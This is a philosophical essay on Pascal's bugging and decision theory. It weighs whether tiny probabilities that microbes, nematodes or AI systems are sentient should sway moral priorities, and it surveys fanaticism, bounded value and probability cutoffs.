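Sebo accepts Pascal's bugging in theory but expects practical limits to weaken it. One limit is that we may not have the knowledge or power to help microbes. He distinguishes having very little knowledge or power from having none, which would let us leave microbes out. Having very little only adds another small factor to the calculation. With Tomasik's discount of 10^-12, the soil's microbes are worth 3 × 10^17 humans. If we could do only a millionth as much for each microbe as for a human, relative to what each can feel, the microbes would still be worth 37 times the human population.

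A stronger reason for leaving them out is that we don't know which changes are improvements. Tomasik suggests that killing bacteria usually just leaves their food for others, so more die in the end. He thinks cremation prevents some bacterial suffering because it leaves nothing to decompose. By the same logic, an oil spill that fed an estimated 10^23 microbial cells did harm. At a discount of 10^-12, those cells count as much as 100 billion people, about twelve times the number alive. But if the cells had good lives, the spill did good on the same scale. Grilo guessed that soil microbes have bad lives on average, so he recommended expanding farmland to reduce their numbers, although he put the chance that their lives are bad at slightly below 50 percent. A guess so close to even odds, about organisms that nobody has good reason to think feel anything, can't support a recommendation.

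For shrimp and nematodes, doubts like these were a reason to fund research. But Henry Howard, commenting on *What would you do to increase the welfare of sentient soil animals*, said that even with a billion dollars he wouldn't know how to begin finding out whether soil microbes are sentient or whether their lives are good. Grilo answered that Rethink Priorities could extend its welfare range estimates to some of them, but Fischer has said his models are not suitable for such organisms.

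Sebo's other limit concerns the distant future. What happens to humanity will probably determine how many sentient beings ever exist and how well they live, so a utilitarian may have to look after humans now for the sake of everyone who comes later. In Sebo's example, climate change might increase the number of small animals, and therefore total welfare if their lives are good, which would make warming look beneficial in the short term. But if warming also makes human extinction more likely, it is bad overall, which agrees with common sense, though for a very unusual reason.

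The protection puts humans first only until they can create and look after other kinds of beings. Sebo doubts that the best future population would consist of beings like us. He expects either many more, much smaller beings or far fewer, much larger ones, and he thinks artificial minds could be both more numerous and better off than biological ones.

### The objection that Sebo stops too early

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that Sebo's principles support more radical conclusions than he draws. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo treats several views as having a real chance of being correct: that insects and perhaps microbes matter morally, that all beings who matter have an equal stake in life, that value adds up across individuals, and that equal interests count equally whatever the species. Together, these views seem to require us to divert a runaway trolley away from two ants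 and towards a human stranger. If microbial life has equal weight too, taking antibiotics looks monstrous.

They concede that each view can be a realistic possibility even if the combination isn't. If the four views were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of being correct, the chance that all four are correct would be one in 10,000. Even that small a chance would still matter in an expected-value calculation. A human body contains roughly 4 × 10^13 bacteria, so if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of counting as much as the human, together they would count, in expectation, as much as four billion people.

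Sebo writes that he may permissibly neglect such risks in many cases and needn't devote his life to the microbes in his own body. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong can't find the basis for this. Sebo also says that our moral faculties are outdated, so it is awkward for him to rely on them when a conclusion seems absurd. Antibiotics may be easier to defend than Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest, because other bacteria soon replace the ones that die and nobody knows whether the change is good or bad for bacteria overall. But that defence depends on our ignorance about bacteria and would fail if we learned more.

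Their criticism is harder to answer where we do know how to help. Sebo recommends policies that benefit humans and other animals together, such as ending factory farming, and "at least some sacrifices for nonhumans while still meeting our own needs". He allows people to favour those they are close to, those they have harmed and those they are best placed to help. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why meeting our own needs should be non-negotiable if the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours. They compare his advice to telling a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less, which might be the best way to reduce the horror in practice but wouldn't be entirely frank.

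Sebo gives a partial answer in his argument about the long run, which is that a species that neglected its own needs could not help anyone for long. This justifies keeping humanity healthy, educated and secure, but not everything that people in rich countries now spend on themselves. It also makes human priority depend on a forecast. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong wish he would describe the world in which the forecast comes true. They imagine a modest human population working as janitors on a planet covered with server farms, which have a 1 percent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AI minds. As far as they can tell, his framework permits this future. They take no position on whether people should accept it or reject whichever principle leads to it.

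## The proposal to count every probability, however small

Sebo accepts, at least in theory, that enough microbes can take priority over humanity. Many people assume his mistake is the last step, multiplying a minute chance of sentience by an enormous population. Philosophers who work on decision theory have examined that step closely, mostly through gambles with human lives, which raise the same question of whether a tiny probability of something vast can outweigh a certain good. Every way of answering no is also hard to accept.

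### A chain from one person to one in a billion

Suppose a donor can either relieve one person's pain or help ten beings of another kind, which are 90 percent likely to be sentient and would each gain as much as the person if they are. Helping the ten seems better. Suppose the donor could instead help a hundred beings of a third kind, at 81 percent, or a thousand of a fourth, at 73 percent. Each step cuts the probability of sentience by a tenth and multiplies the number of beings by ten, so expected welfare goes up ninefold. After 44 steps the probability is about 1 percent, and after 197 it is just under one in a billion. If every step is an improvement, helping the last group is better than helping the person, even though almost certainly nobody in that group feels anything.

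Philosophers call this a continuum argument. *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates it with a story in which the devil visits someone with a year to live. He offers a 0.999 probability of ten happy years, and otherwise immediate death. Then he offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1 percent lower, then a thousand, and so on. After ten trades, the person has a 99 percent chance of ten billion years. After 50,000, the chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10^21. It is obviously wise to stop early, but no single trade seems like the one to refuse.

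The argument has two premises, and a critic has to reject one of them. The first is that a large enough increase in numbers can always make up for a slightly lower credence. The second is transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

With tenfold steps, a chain that starts with one being exceeds Earth's 10^30 or so bacteria and archaea after 30 steps, when the credence is still 4 percent. Smaller steps avoid this problem. If the number of beings grows by only 40 percent each time, 197 steps lead to about 6 × 10^28 beings, which is fewer than the microbes in the world's soil. Each step still raises expected welfare by 26 percent, but that is much less tempting than a ninefold gain, and a cautious donor might refuse it. Real bacteria would presumably also gain far less than a person, so the chain would need more of them and would run out sooner. The argument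 is therefore more persuasive for hypothetical populations than for existing microbes.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas use the chain to show that every theory about the value of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or intransitive.

Under a reckless theory, also called a fanatical one, people should give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. A donor who followed such a theory would let every living human die for a one-in-10^100 chance of helping enough atoms.

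A timid theory allows people to pass up a gain of any size to avoid a tiny extra risk. A timid donor might follow the chain down to a one-in-a-million credence that the beings are sentient, and then stop. The donor would rather help a thousand beings at that credence than any number of beings, even 10^100, at nine tenths of that credence.

An intransitive donor takes all 197 steps and still prefers the one person to the last group. Their preferences are circular, so somebody could lead them through the same exchanges repeatedly, charging a small fee for each one.

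Francis's *Summary* gives everyday examples of the first two faults. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you might win the lottery tomorrow. Most of us avoid both faults in ordinary life, but Beckstead and Thomas show that no consistent rule avoids both in every case.

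Most people who reject Pascal's bugging are timid in this sense, whether they ignore credences below some cutoff or put a ceiling on value. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks timidity is easier to defend than it looks. Some people are bald even though no single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald. If "negligible" is vague in the same way, we should not expect to find the exact step in the chain at which a probability becomes negligible. This seems a fair reply to the charge that any stopping point is arbitrary, though a donor with a budget still has to choose one.

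### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) appeared in the journal *Ethics*. He introduced it in a forum post, *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, where he said he knew of no philosopher who had explicitly defended fanaticism in print. In January 2025, *Ethics* published another paper on the subject, *On the Offense against Fanaticism* by Bottomley and Williamson (2024).

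Wilkinson's main example is a choice of where to donate $2,000. One charity will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run computations on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The second donation has a minute probability of allowing infinitely many blissful minds to exist on positronium. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the malaria charity, but he doesn't trust it. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

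These findings weaken the appeal to intuition. They also cast doubt on anyone's ability to judge that the chance of sentience in bacteria is 10^-8 rather than 10^-25, since people who can't tell 1 in 100 from 1 in a million are unlikely to be better at distinguishing even smaller probabilities.

His arguments for the proposal concern what a person must accept if they reject it. Suppose a donor would save one life rather than take a one-in-a-billion chance of helping microbes, however many microbes it might help. Would they give up something smaller for that chance, such as curing one headache?

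If they would give up the headache cure, their ranking changes when everything at stake grows in the same proportion. This is odd for someone who thinks that the millionth life matters as much as the first. If they would not give up even the headache cure, or anything smaller, there must be two credences between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as we like, such that saving any number of beings from agony at the lower credence is no better than sparing one being an itch at the higher.

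Wilkinson thinks both of these are more absurd than fanaticism. A believer in vague boundaries will reply that the cliff looks absurd only because we have tried to say exactly where it is, but vagueness doesn't help with the headache.

### Lives on a distant planet

One argument for fanaticism relies on separability, the principle that events we cannot affect make no difference to what we ought to do. For example, whether to fund a hospital should not depend on how many people are happy 500 light years away.

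Barrett illustrates the argument with five equally likely states of the world. A safe option creates one happy life in every state. A gamble creates 1,000 in one state and none in the others. A distant planet that we can't influence will have between zero and four happy lives, depending on the state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
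| Gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe option plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gamble plus planet | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the last two rows, both options give equal chances of totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the remaining fifth of cases, the safe option gives a total of 5 and the gamble gives 1,000. The gamble therefore stochastically dominates the safe option, because it is at least as likely to reach any given total and more likely to reach some. This makes the gamble better when the planet is there. By separability, the planet is irrelevant to the comparison, so the gamble must also be better without it.

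Accepting a one-in-five gamble is not very fanatical, but the same construction works with a billion columns, where the chance of winning is one in a billion. The prize then has to be just over a billion lives, the point at which the gamble's expected value exceeds one life. So for gambles of this shape, the two principles imply the ordinary expected-value ranking as well as fanaticism.

Someone who still refuses must say that the distant planet matters. Wilkinson illustrates this with the ancient past. He proves that if fanaticism is false, some uncertainty about how well life went in a long-dead civilisation would make a gamble better than a safe option, even though the gamble would be no better if we were sure. His example is the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have a lot to learn. A donor might know that they would judge the gamble no better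 than the safe option whatever the excavations found, but still have to judge it better until someone excavates.

### How the principles conflict

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) found that if the number of happy lives is all that matters, separability and stochastic dominance contradict each other, whether or not fanaticism is true. His proof uses lotteries with no largest prize.

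Suppose two lotteries each depend on how many tosses a coin takes to land heads. The first creates 2 happy lives if it takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The second has the same chances but creates one life fewer in each case, so the first is clearly better. By separability, running the first lottery both here and on a distant planet must then be better than running the second in both places.

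But Russell can link the two worse lotteries with an extra coin. If it lands heads, the lottery here creates one life, and the distant one creates one fewer than twice what the better lottery would have created. If it lands tails, they swap. Each still has a half chance of 1 life, a quarter chance of 3 and an eighth chance of 7, as a worse lottery should. Together, though, they create exactly twice what the better lottery would have, because the one life from one lottery makes up for the one subtracted from the other. The two better lotteries also create that many when they both depend on the same tosses. So one pair is supposed to be better than the other, although both pairs create the same number of lives however the coins land.

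Russell keeps stochastic dominance, so he concludes that either separability is false or something besides the number of happy lives matters, such as where people live them. Those who count only the number can restrict separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and this weaker version still implies fanaticism. But the intuition behind separability was that distant lives are irrelevant to our choices, and it is hard to see why that should depend on whether the list of possible outcomes is finite.

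The Indus Valley argument assumes that if you would judge one option no better than another whatever you learned, then it is no better now. This creates a worse problem, because Russell shows that the assumption, together with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false, so it can't support a case for fanaticism. Weaker versions of the assumption can support the case, but only with extra premises. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and says that every remaining consistent view is very strange.

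### Paying to keep what you have

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that is certain to leave them worse off. The best-known money pump against fanatics works because they have to value a lottery with no largest prize above every outcome it could have.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* describes how the pump works for someone who values each extra dollar equally:

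1. She owns a ticket that pays $3, $5, $9 and so on, always a dollar more than a standard ticket that pays $2, $4, $8 and so on.
2. Once her ticket has paid out, any sum she has won will seem worth less to her than an unused standard ticket. She would then pay $100 to exchange her winnings for one.
3. She can see this coming. For $50 now, she can commit herself to keeping her own ticket.
4. Keeping the better ticket at a cost of $50 beats ending up with the worse one at a cost of $100, so she pays.

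She has paid $50 for something she could have kept for nothing by turning down every offer. In Barrett's version, she starts with the standard ticket, pays a little to trade it for the better one, and then pays any finite price to get the standard ticket back. Barrett concedes that people who ignore small probabilities can also be money-pumped, but thinks the fanatic's money pumps are worse because her losses have no limit.

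Nobody can issue a ticket like this, and Kosonen leaves it open whether infinite cases should affect our views about finite ones. A donor who compares humans only with the organisms on Earth never has to value an unlimited prize, because the number of bacteria is limited. But Russell would not exempt this donor. He thinks there are infinitely many live possibilities for what our universe is like, so a theory that fails in infinite cases may already have a problem.

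A more practical objection applies to microbes. Barrett points out that on a fanatical view, given some modest assumptions, any chance of infinite value is better than any finite good. Nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is impossible. A donor who counts every probability should therefore look for whatever action makes an infinitely good outcome very slightly more likely, such as research on positronium, instead of helping bacteria. The same multiplication that takes Sebo's argument from humans to microbes also takes it from microbes to these actions.

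### A ceiling on value

The main alternative within standard decision theory is to limit how much an outcome can count. Some philosophers say that value itself has an upper limit. Others say that value can grow forever, but that its utility, meaning the weight a rational person gives it in decisions, has an upper limit. Either way, a very unlikely outcome can no longer outweigh the alternatives just because it involves a large enough population.

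Suppose the ceiling is 100 points and a world with N happy human lives, or the equivalent in other beings, scores 100 × N ÷ (N + 10 billion).

| Happy lives, or the equivalent | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 50 |
| 20 billion | 66.7 |
| 100 billion | 90.9 |
| 1 trillion | 99.0 |
| 10 trillion | 99.9 |

If there are 10 billion people and no other sentient beings, the score is 50, and each extra human life adds about 2.5 billionths of a point. Suppose we add 10^30 happy bacteria, with a one-in-a-billion chance that bacteria are sentient and, if they are, a billionth of a human's welfare for each. Without a ceiling, they would be worth 10^12 human lives in expectation. With the ceiling, they can add at most the remaining 50 points, however many bacteria we add, and a one-in-a-billion chance of 50 points is worth the same as 20 extra people.

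The ceiling also shrinks large and certain gains to people. Going from 1 trillion happy lives to 10 trillion adds less than one point, which is less than the first 400 million extra lives add to a world of 10 billion. The ceiling also violates separability, because how much a life counts depends on how many good lives there have been elsewhere, including in ancient Egypt. Russell describes a version that avoids this by giving near and distant events separate ceilings, but then moving happy people from one region to another could change the value of the world.

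Barrett gives a starker example. Someone is almost sure that the world contains 10^10 happy people, but there is a 10^-18 chance that they are alone in it. They can either add 10^60 lives if the other people exist or add one life if they don't. If 10^10 happy lives already bring total value close enough to its ceiling, they should choose the single life, which will almost certainly never exist, a result Barrett calls worse than fanatical.

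Doubt about sentience has the same structure, because it is also doubt about how much welfare the world already contains. If insects feel nothing, the world in the example scores 50. If all 10^19 of them have good lives, each with a millionth of a human's welfare, the world already scores 99.9, and another unit of welfare adds about 250,000 times less to the score than it would if insects felt nothing. Someone who is 90 percent sure that insects are sentient might have to choose between producing a million units of welfare for insects and 100 for people. Without a ceiling, helping insects has the higher expected value, by 900,000 units to 100. With the ceiling, helping people raises the expected score nearly three times as much, almost entirely because of the 10 percent chance that insects feel nothing.

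So a ceiling low enough to stop bacteria from dominating the calculation can also override a 90 percent credence in sentience. We could raise the ceiling until insects count properly again, but then bacteria would dominate again too.

### Small chances and small changes

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that a ceiling doesn't even reliably prevent fanatical behaviour. In practice, people rarely choose between a certainty and a tiny chance. A voter slightly shifts the odds of an election that could go either way, and someone who works to prevent human extinction slightly reduces an existing risk.

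In such cases a ceiling can make things worse. When the world above scores 99.9, saving one life adds only about 10^-14 points, because the score is already so close to the ceiling. Reducing the risk of losing everything by 10^-15 adds ten times as much. Ordinary expected value would favour saving the life, since a 10^-15 chance of preserving 10 trillion lives is worth only a hundredth of a life.

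Tarsney shows that always preferring a sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability leads to circular preferences. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 equally likely tickets, each worth 1,001 units. Someone offers to raise the value of every ticket by 1 unit, on condition that one ticket loses 1,001. The gain is certain and the chance of holding the unlucky ticket is only one in a thousand, so a person who disregards chances of that size accepts. They accept the same offer again and again, with a different unlucky ticket each time. After 1,000 rounds, every ticket has gained 1,000 units and lost 1,001, so the person is certain to get 1,000 units instead of the 1,001 they were certain to get at the start.

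Tarsney prefers a permissive view to one that requires fanaticism. On the permissive view, a rational person may have no settled preference between a safe option and a fanatical gamble. A donor could then ignore bacteria without being irrational, so long as their choices over time don't add up to a sure loss. But helping bacteria might not be irrational either, which many critics of Pascal's bugging will find too lenient.

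### Doubt about what is already the case

These arguments are about events that may or may not happen, such as a coin landing heads or a research project succeeding. By contrast, bacteria either feel something or they don't, and nothing we do will change which is true.

Formally, it makes no difference whether the probabilities describe chance events, such as coin tosses, or degrees of confidence. Wilkinson says his probabilities can be read as degrees of confidence, and his own example includes a doubt of this sort, because nobody knows whether minds running on positronium would matter morally. His argument requires only that they might. The chain from one person to one in a billion also works on either reading.

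But some of the supporting arguments are weaker for sentience. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to maximising expected value because it gives the best average result only over many repetitions, and each of us lives once. Wilkinson answers that many people's choices shape the world, so if they all take long shots, some will succeed. That is reasonable for a thousand unrelated research projects but doesn't help with bacteria, because donors who bet on bacterial sentience will all be right or all be wrong, as will donors who bet on shrimp.

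Separability is also harder to apply. According to Barrett, Wilkinson has since defended a version that avoids Russell's contradiction by covering only distant events that are probabilistically independent of the choice at hand. But if bacteria here are sentient, presumably so are similar organisms in ancient Egypt and on any other planet that has them. The distant welfare therefore isn't independent of whether bacteria here are sentient, and the restricted principle doesn't apply. It might still show that helping bacteria would be best in a universe with no others like them, but our universe does have others. Barrett makes the same point with other facts that could link near and distant events, such as the laws of physics.

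In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek suggests a distinction that might separate doubts about sentience from ordinary long shots. In his example, two people ask for your pocket change. A shifty man promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. A warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Most people would accept only the warlord's offer, even if both had the same expected value. Kaczmarek thinks this is because snow in Los Angeles is a rare event in a world we understand, while the magic could happen only if our whole picture of the world were wrong. He argues that a rational person may ignore possibilities that arise only in theories they scarcely believe.

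Bacterial pain looks more like the magic case than the snow case, since it depends on which theory of consciousness is true and not on luck. But the distinction helps only people who have very little confidence in all the relevant theories put together. Someone who gives panpsychism a 7 percent chance can't call it outlandish. They might answer that they give only one chance in a hundred million to the specific version on which bacteria not only have experiences but suffer. Whether they may ignore the possibility then depends on how finely they divide the theories, and Kaczmarek gives no rule for that.

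Probabilities of sentience also differ from coin-toss probabilities in where they come from. Coin tosses can be arranged to give a probability of one in a billion, and we can check the coin. Nobody knows of a series of organisms each exactly nine tenths as likely to be sentient as the last, and below a probability of about one in a thousand, nobody could tell if they had found one. A defender of fanaticism can reply that the coins establish the principle, which then applies to any credence of the same size. That seems right, but the principle gives great weight to a number the donor has no way of estimating.

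Schwitzgebel would rather not choose between these theories. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, he points out that humans managed without formal decision theory for most of their history. He argues that if it leads to paradox when the values are enormous, we can stop using it there without being irrational. This avoids the choice between recklessness, timidity and intransitivity, which only faces someone who wants one theory to rank every prospect. But it doesn't establish where the theory stops working. Multiplying seems sensible for shrimp, with a one in ten chance of sentience, and hopeless for a litre of empty space. Soil nematodes are somewhere in between, and a donor who stops multiplying there still has to decide where to give.

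## The proposal to ignore probabilities below a cutoff

The simplest way to decide when to stop multiplying is to choose a probability in advance and treat anything less likely as impossible. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714 to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play a coin-tossing game with no largest prize. A donor who follows the rule can ignore any kind of being whose chance of sentience is below the cutoff, however many of them there are.

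### Where defenders put the line

In the simplest form of the rule, a donor lists the possible outcomes of an action, removes those less likely than the cutoff, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then calculates expected value as usual. Suppose the cutoff is one in 10,000 and the donor gives bacteria a one-in-100-million chance of being sentient. The donor removes that possibility, so the expected gain from helping bacteria is zero, however many bacteria there are. If the donor instead put the chance at one in 5,000, the possibility would stay in the calculation and be multiplied by the number of bacteria as usual.

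Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes several proposed cutoffs. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, which he thought worried nobody. Bradley Monton, who defended the rule in 2019, treats 50 tails in a row as negligible, so his cutoff is about one in 2 quadrillion.

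Monton also listed the cutoffs other people had proposed, which range from one in 10,000 down to one in 10 quadrillion, a trillionfold difference. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal thought there was a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger would pay. With Monton's own cutoff, Pascal would have ignored that chance and kept his wallet. The lowest cutoff on the list is exactly equal to Pascal's credence.

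Monton thinks people ought to ignore such chances. The philosopher Nicholas Smith makes the weaker claim that people may ignore them but don't have to. On Smith's view, a donor who gives to bacteria and a donor who refuses can both be rational, much as on Tarsney's permissive view. Smith doesn't propose one cutoff for every situation. He also allows that the permission might not cover gambles with finitely many outcomes, in which case it may not help a donor choosing between nematodes and people.

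### Sebo and Long's bar for AI systems

Sebo and Long use a cutoff to argue that more beings deserve consideration. They claim that people owe some consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. They use consciousness, meaning any experience at all, as a stand-in for sentience because they expect consciousness to be harder for a machine to achieve. To be generous to sceptics, they assume that a chance is negligible if it is below one in a thousand. That is ten times the highest cutoff on Monton's list, so anyone who accepts a cutoff from the list has to accept that a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough for consideration. Sebo and Long would prefer a cutoff of one in 10,000 or lower.

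In their case for 2030, Sebo and Long consider ten conditions that consciousness might require and AI might not meet. The first is a biological body, or something that only biology can do. Eight more are features that various theories require, such as perceiving one's surroundings, pursuing goals, or broadcasting information throughout the system. The tenth stands for anything the list has missed. For each condition, they estimate the chance that it is both necessary and still unmet in 2030, and then they multiply together the chances of getting past each one. If a system had an even chance of getting past each condition, the product would be 1 in 1,024. Their estimates are deliberately pessimistic, with a very high chance that biology is necessary and no chance that AI will meet that condition, and the product is still about one in a thousand.

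Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the obstacles are independent. Sebo and Long say the obstacles probably aren't. They expect a system that has one of these features to be more likely to have the others, which would raise the resulting probability. They offer the table to show how confident a sceptic has to be, not as a measurement.

A low threshold also makes this kind of argument easier to win, because few people feel able to say that a claim about other minds has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to the same move in debates about human extinction, where people assign a nontrivial probability to a surprising claim without much new evidence. The objection only partly applies to Sebo and Long, because they survey theories of consciousness. It applies most clearly where they say it would be arrogant to assume that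 very undemanding theories, on which processing information might be enough for consciousness, are false.

Even when a being's chance of having moral standing is above the cutoff, some effects on it may be ignored. Sebo and Long imagine a being with a one-in-40 chance of having moral standing and an action with a one-in-40 chance of harming it if it does. The chance that the action harms a being with moral standing is therefore 1 in 1,600. Someone who uses a cutoff of one in a thousand may ignore this effect, but they have to consider the being to find that out.

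### What the cutoffs leave out

The table applies four cutoffs to credences from earlier in the discussion.

| Kind of being | Credence in sentience | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed shrimp | 10 to 43 percent | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Soil nematodes | 1 to 7 percent | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
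| Some AI systems by 2030 | At least 1 in 1,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Bacteria | 1 in 100 million | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |

The cutoffs exclude only bacteria, and Monton's does not exclude even them. Nematodes are above every cutoff, although the probability assigned to their sentience is based on little more than a few researchers' opinions. They would still be above every cutoff if the donor applied it to the combined probability that nematodes are sentient, that their lives are bad, and that farmland reduces their numbers. Suppose the chance that they are sentient is 1 percent, the chance that their lives are bad if they are sentient is 58.7 percent, and the chance that farmland reduces their numbers is 70 percent. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 0.4 percent, four times the highest cutoff in the table.

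Once a being's probability of sentience is above the cutoff, its numbers count in full. A cutoff therefore changes a decision only when the credence is below the cutoff but above the break-even credence. The break-even credence is 4 percent for the shrimp in Clatterbuck's model and 1 in 415 for cage-free campaigns weighed against soil animals. Both are higher than all four cutoffs, so none of the cutoffs could change either result. For GiveWell's charities, the break-even credence is 1 in 1.3 million. Buffon's cutoff would matter there to somebody like Nick Laing, who gives nematodes less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of sentience. Without it, his credence would need to be below 1 in 1.3 million for him to put people first.

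A cutoff also doesn't affect small moral weights, such as those Tomasik gives bacteria. If he is certain that each bacterium counts for a trillionth as much as a human, there is no small probability to ignore, and the number of bacteria has its full effect on the calculation.

### Why this number?

The most familiar objection is that nobody has a reason to choose one in 10,000 over one in 100,000 as a cutoff. Buffon's argument from mortality would have given about one in 240,000 if he had used the chance of dying within an hour instead of a day. People's indifference to such risks is also hard to interpret. A man of 56 may ignore his chance of dying today because he can't do much about it, but he might still take a free pill that removed it.

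The complaint matters less than one might expect for the cases in the table, because any cutoff between one in a thousand and one in 10 million gives the same four answers. The result for bacteria depends more on the guess about their probability of sentience than on the cutoff. Tomasik and Sebo both considered one in 100 million, which is below every cutoff in that range, while Grilo's calculation gave 0.46 percent, which is above them all.

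There may be no cutoff that rules out only the choices people want to rule out, an objection Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas. Under Monton's cutoff, a one-in-2-quadrillion chance of a large enough prize still outweighs any certain good, which hardly seems less fanatical than acting on a slightly smaller chance. A much higher cutoff would require people to ignore risks that they sensibly guard against.

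Barrett replies, as with the chain of small steps, that the boundary is vague. A parent may look away from a small child for a moment, and at some point this becomes negligent. Nobody can say after how many seconds, but courts still decide negligence cases. Where a sharp line is needed, lawmakers pick one, such as a speed limit, though nobody thinks that driving one mile an hour faster is a different kind of act. A charity evaluator could likewise adopt a cutoff of one in 10,000. This is a good defence of having a cutoff, but it doesn't help with a being whose probability of sentience falls in the vague region, where some people would put nematodes.

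Monton's answer is that the cutoff is subjective within reason. People may differ about how much risk to take, and on his view they may also differ about which chances are too small to bother with. Kosonen finds this plausible for a person's own preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which outcome is better. A gambler who ignores a small chance bears the loss if it happens. If a donor ignores the chance that bacteria suffer, the bacteria bear it, and it is hard to see why their claim should depend on the donor's temperament. (In Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down*, the case for ignoring small chances rests instead on how coarse the evidence for them is.)

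Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) sets a cutoff without choosing a specific probability. On this view, reason requires people to reject an option only if another stochastically dominates it. Because we are always unsure how much good there is in the rest of the world, an option with a higher expected value often dominates, as the gamble did in the distant-planet example. This happens much less easily when the higher expected value comes from a minute chance of an astronomical payoff, so people are often free to decline such gambles. The cutoff therefore depends on how uncertain we are about the value in the rest of the world. That is less arbitrary than basing it on a 56-year-old man's chance of dying, but doubts about whether insects and nematodes are sentient make our uncertainty about the world's total welfare enormous, so it isn't obvious that the cutoff would exclude bacteria.

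### The jump at the line

Another objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the cutoff. Suppose a company plans to run a trillion copies of a program and the cutoff is one in a thousand. If the credence that the program is sentient is 0.11 percent, the copies together have the same expected weight as 1.1 billion copies that are certain to be sentient. At 0.09 percent, they have no weight. No evidence about programs could distinguish 0.11 percent from 0.09 percent, yet the decision depends on that difference. The comparison with speed limits fails here, because setting a speed limit slightly too low does very little harm.

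Monton's remedy, which the forum essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* adopts, lets the weight of a probability shrink smoothly to zero as the probability falls to the cutoff. The simplest way is to subtract the cutoff from every credence. A credence of 0.11 percent then counts as 0.01 percent, and the trillion programs weigh as much as 100 million. This removes the jump and barely changes the weight given to a nematode, whose 1 percent becomes 0.9 percent, but it doesn't show where the weight should reach zero.

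A cutoff still treats all probabilities below it the same. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that people who exclude an improbable state of the world become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same excluded risk. They also won't bet on the excluded state, whatever the odds. Under Buffon's cutoff, a donor who could spare either a thousand or a quadrillion bacteria at no cost would have no reason to choose the quadrillion.

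### How finely to divide the possibilities

The most serious form of the charge is that the result depends on how people group the possibilities. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of organism, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of being sentient, and the cutoff is one in 1,000. A donor who considers each kind separately ignores them all. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one kind is sentient is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5 percent, nearly as high as Clatterbuck's figure for shrimp. It seems reckless to ignore that chance when deciding whether to ban a pollutant that harms all 1,000 kinds.

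If the kinds are either all sentient or all non-sentient, the chance that any of them is sentient stays at one in 10,000. So the donor needs to know how the credences are related, which biologists can rarely say.

Dividing a probability into smaller ones can also bring it below the cutoff. A 1 percent credence that nematodes are sentient might be spread across 20 theories of consciousness, each with a 0.05 percent chance of being the one that is true and includes nematodes. Someone who applies the one-in-a-thousand cutoff to each theory can ignore nematodes completely. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen gives a similar example about human extinction. The risk that a pandemic destroys humanity this century may be well above any sensible cutoff, but the risk that it happens in any particular hour, such as between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055, is tiny. The plain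 rule allows someone to ignore the whole risk for that reason, which would be absurd.

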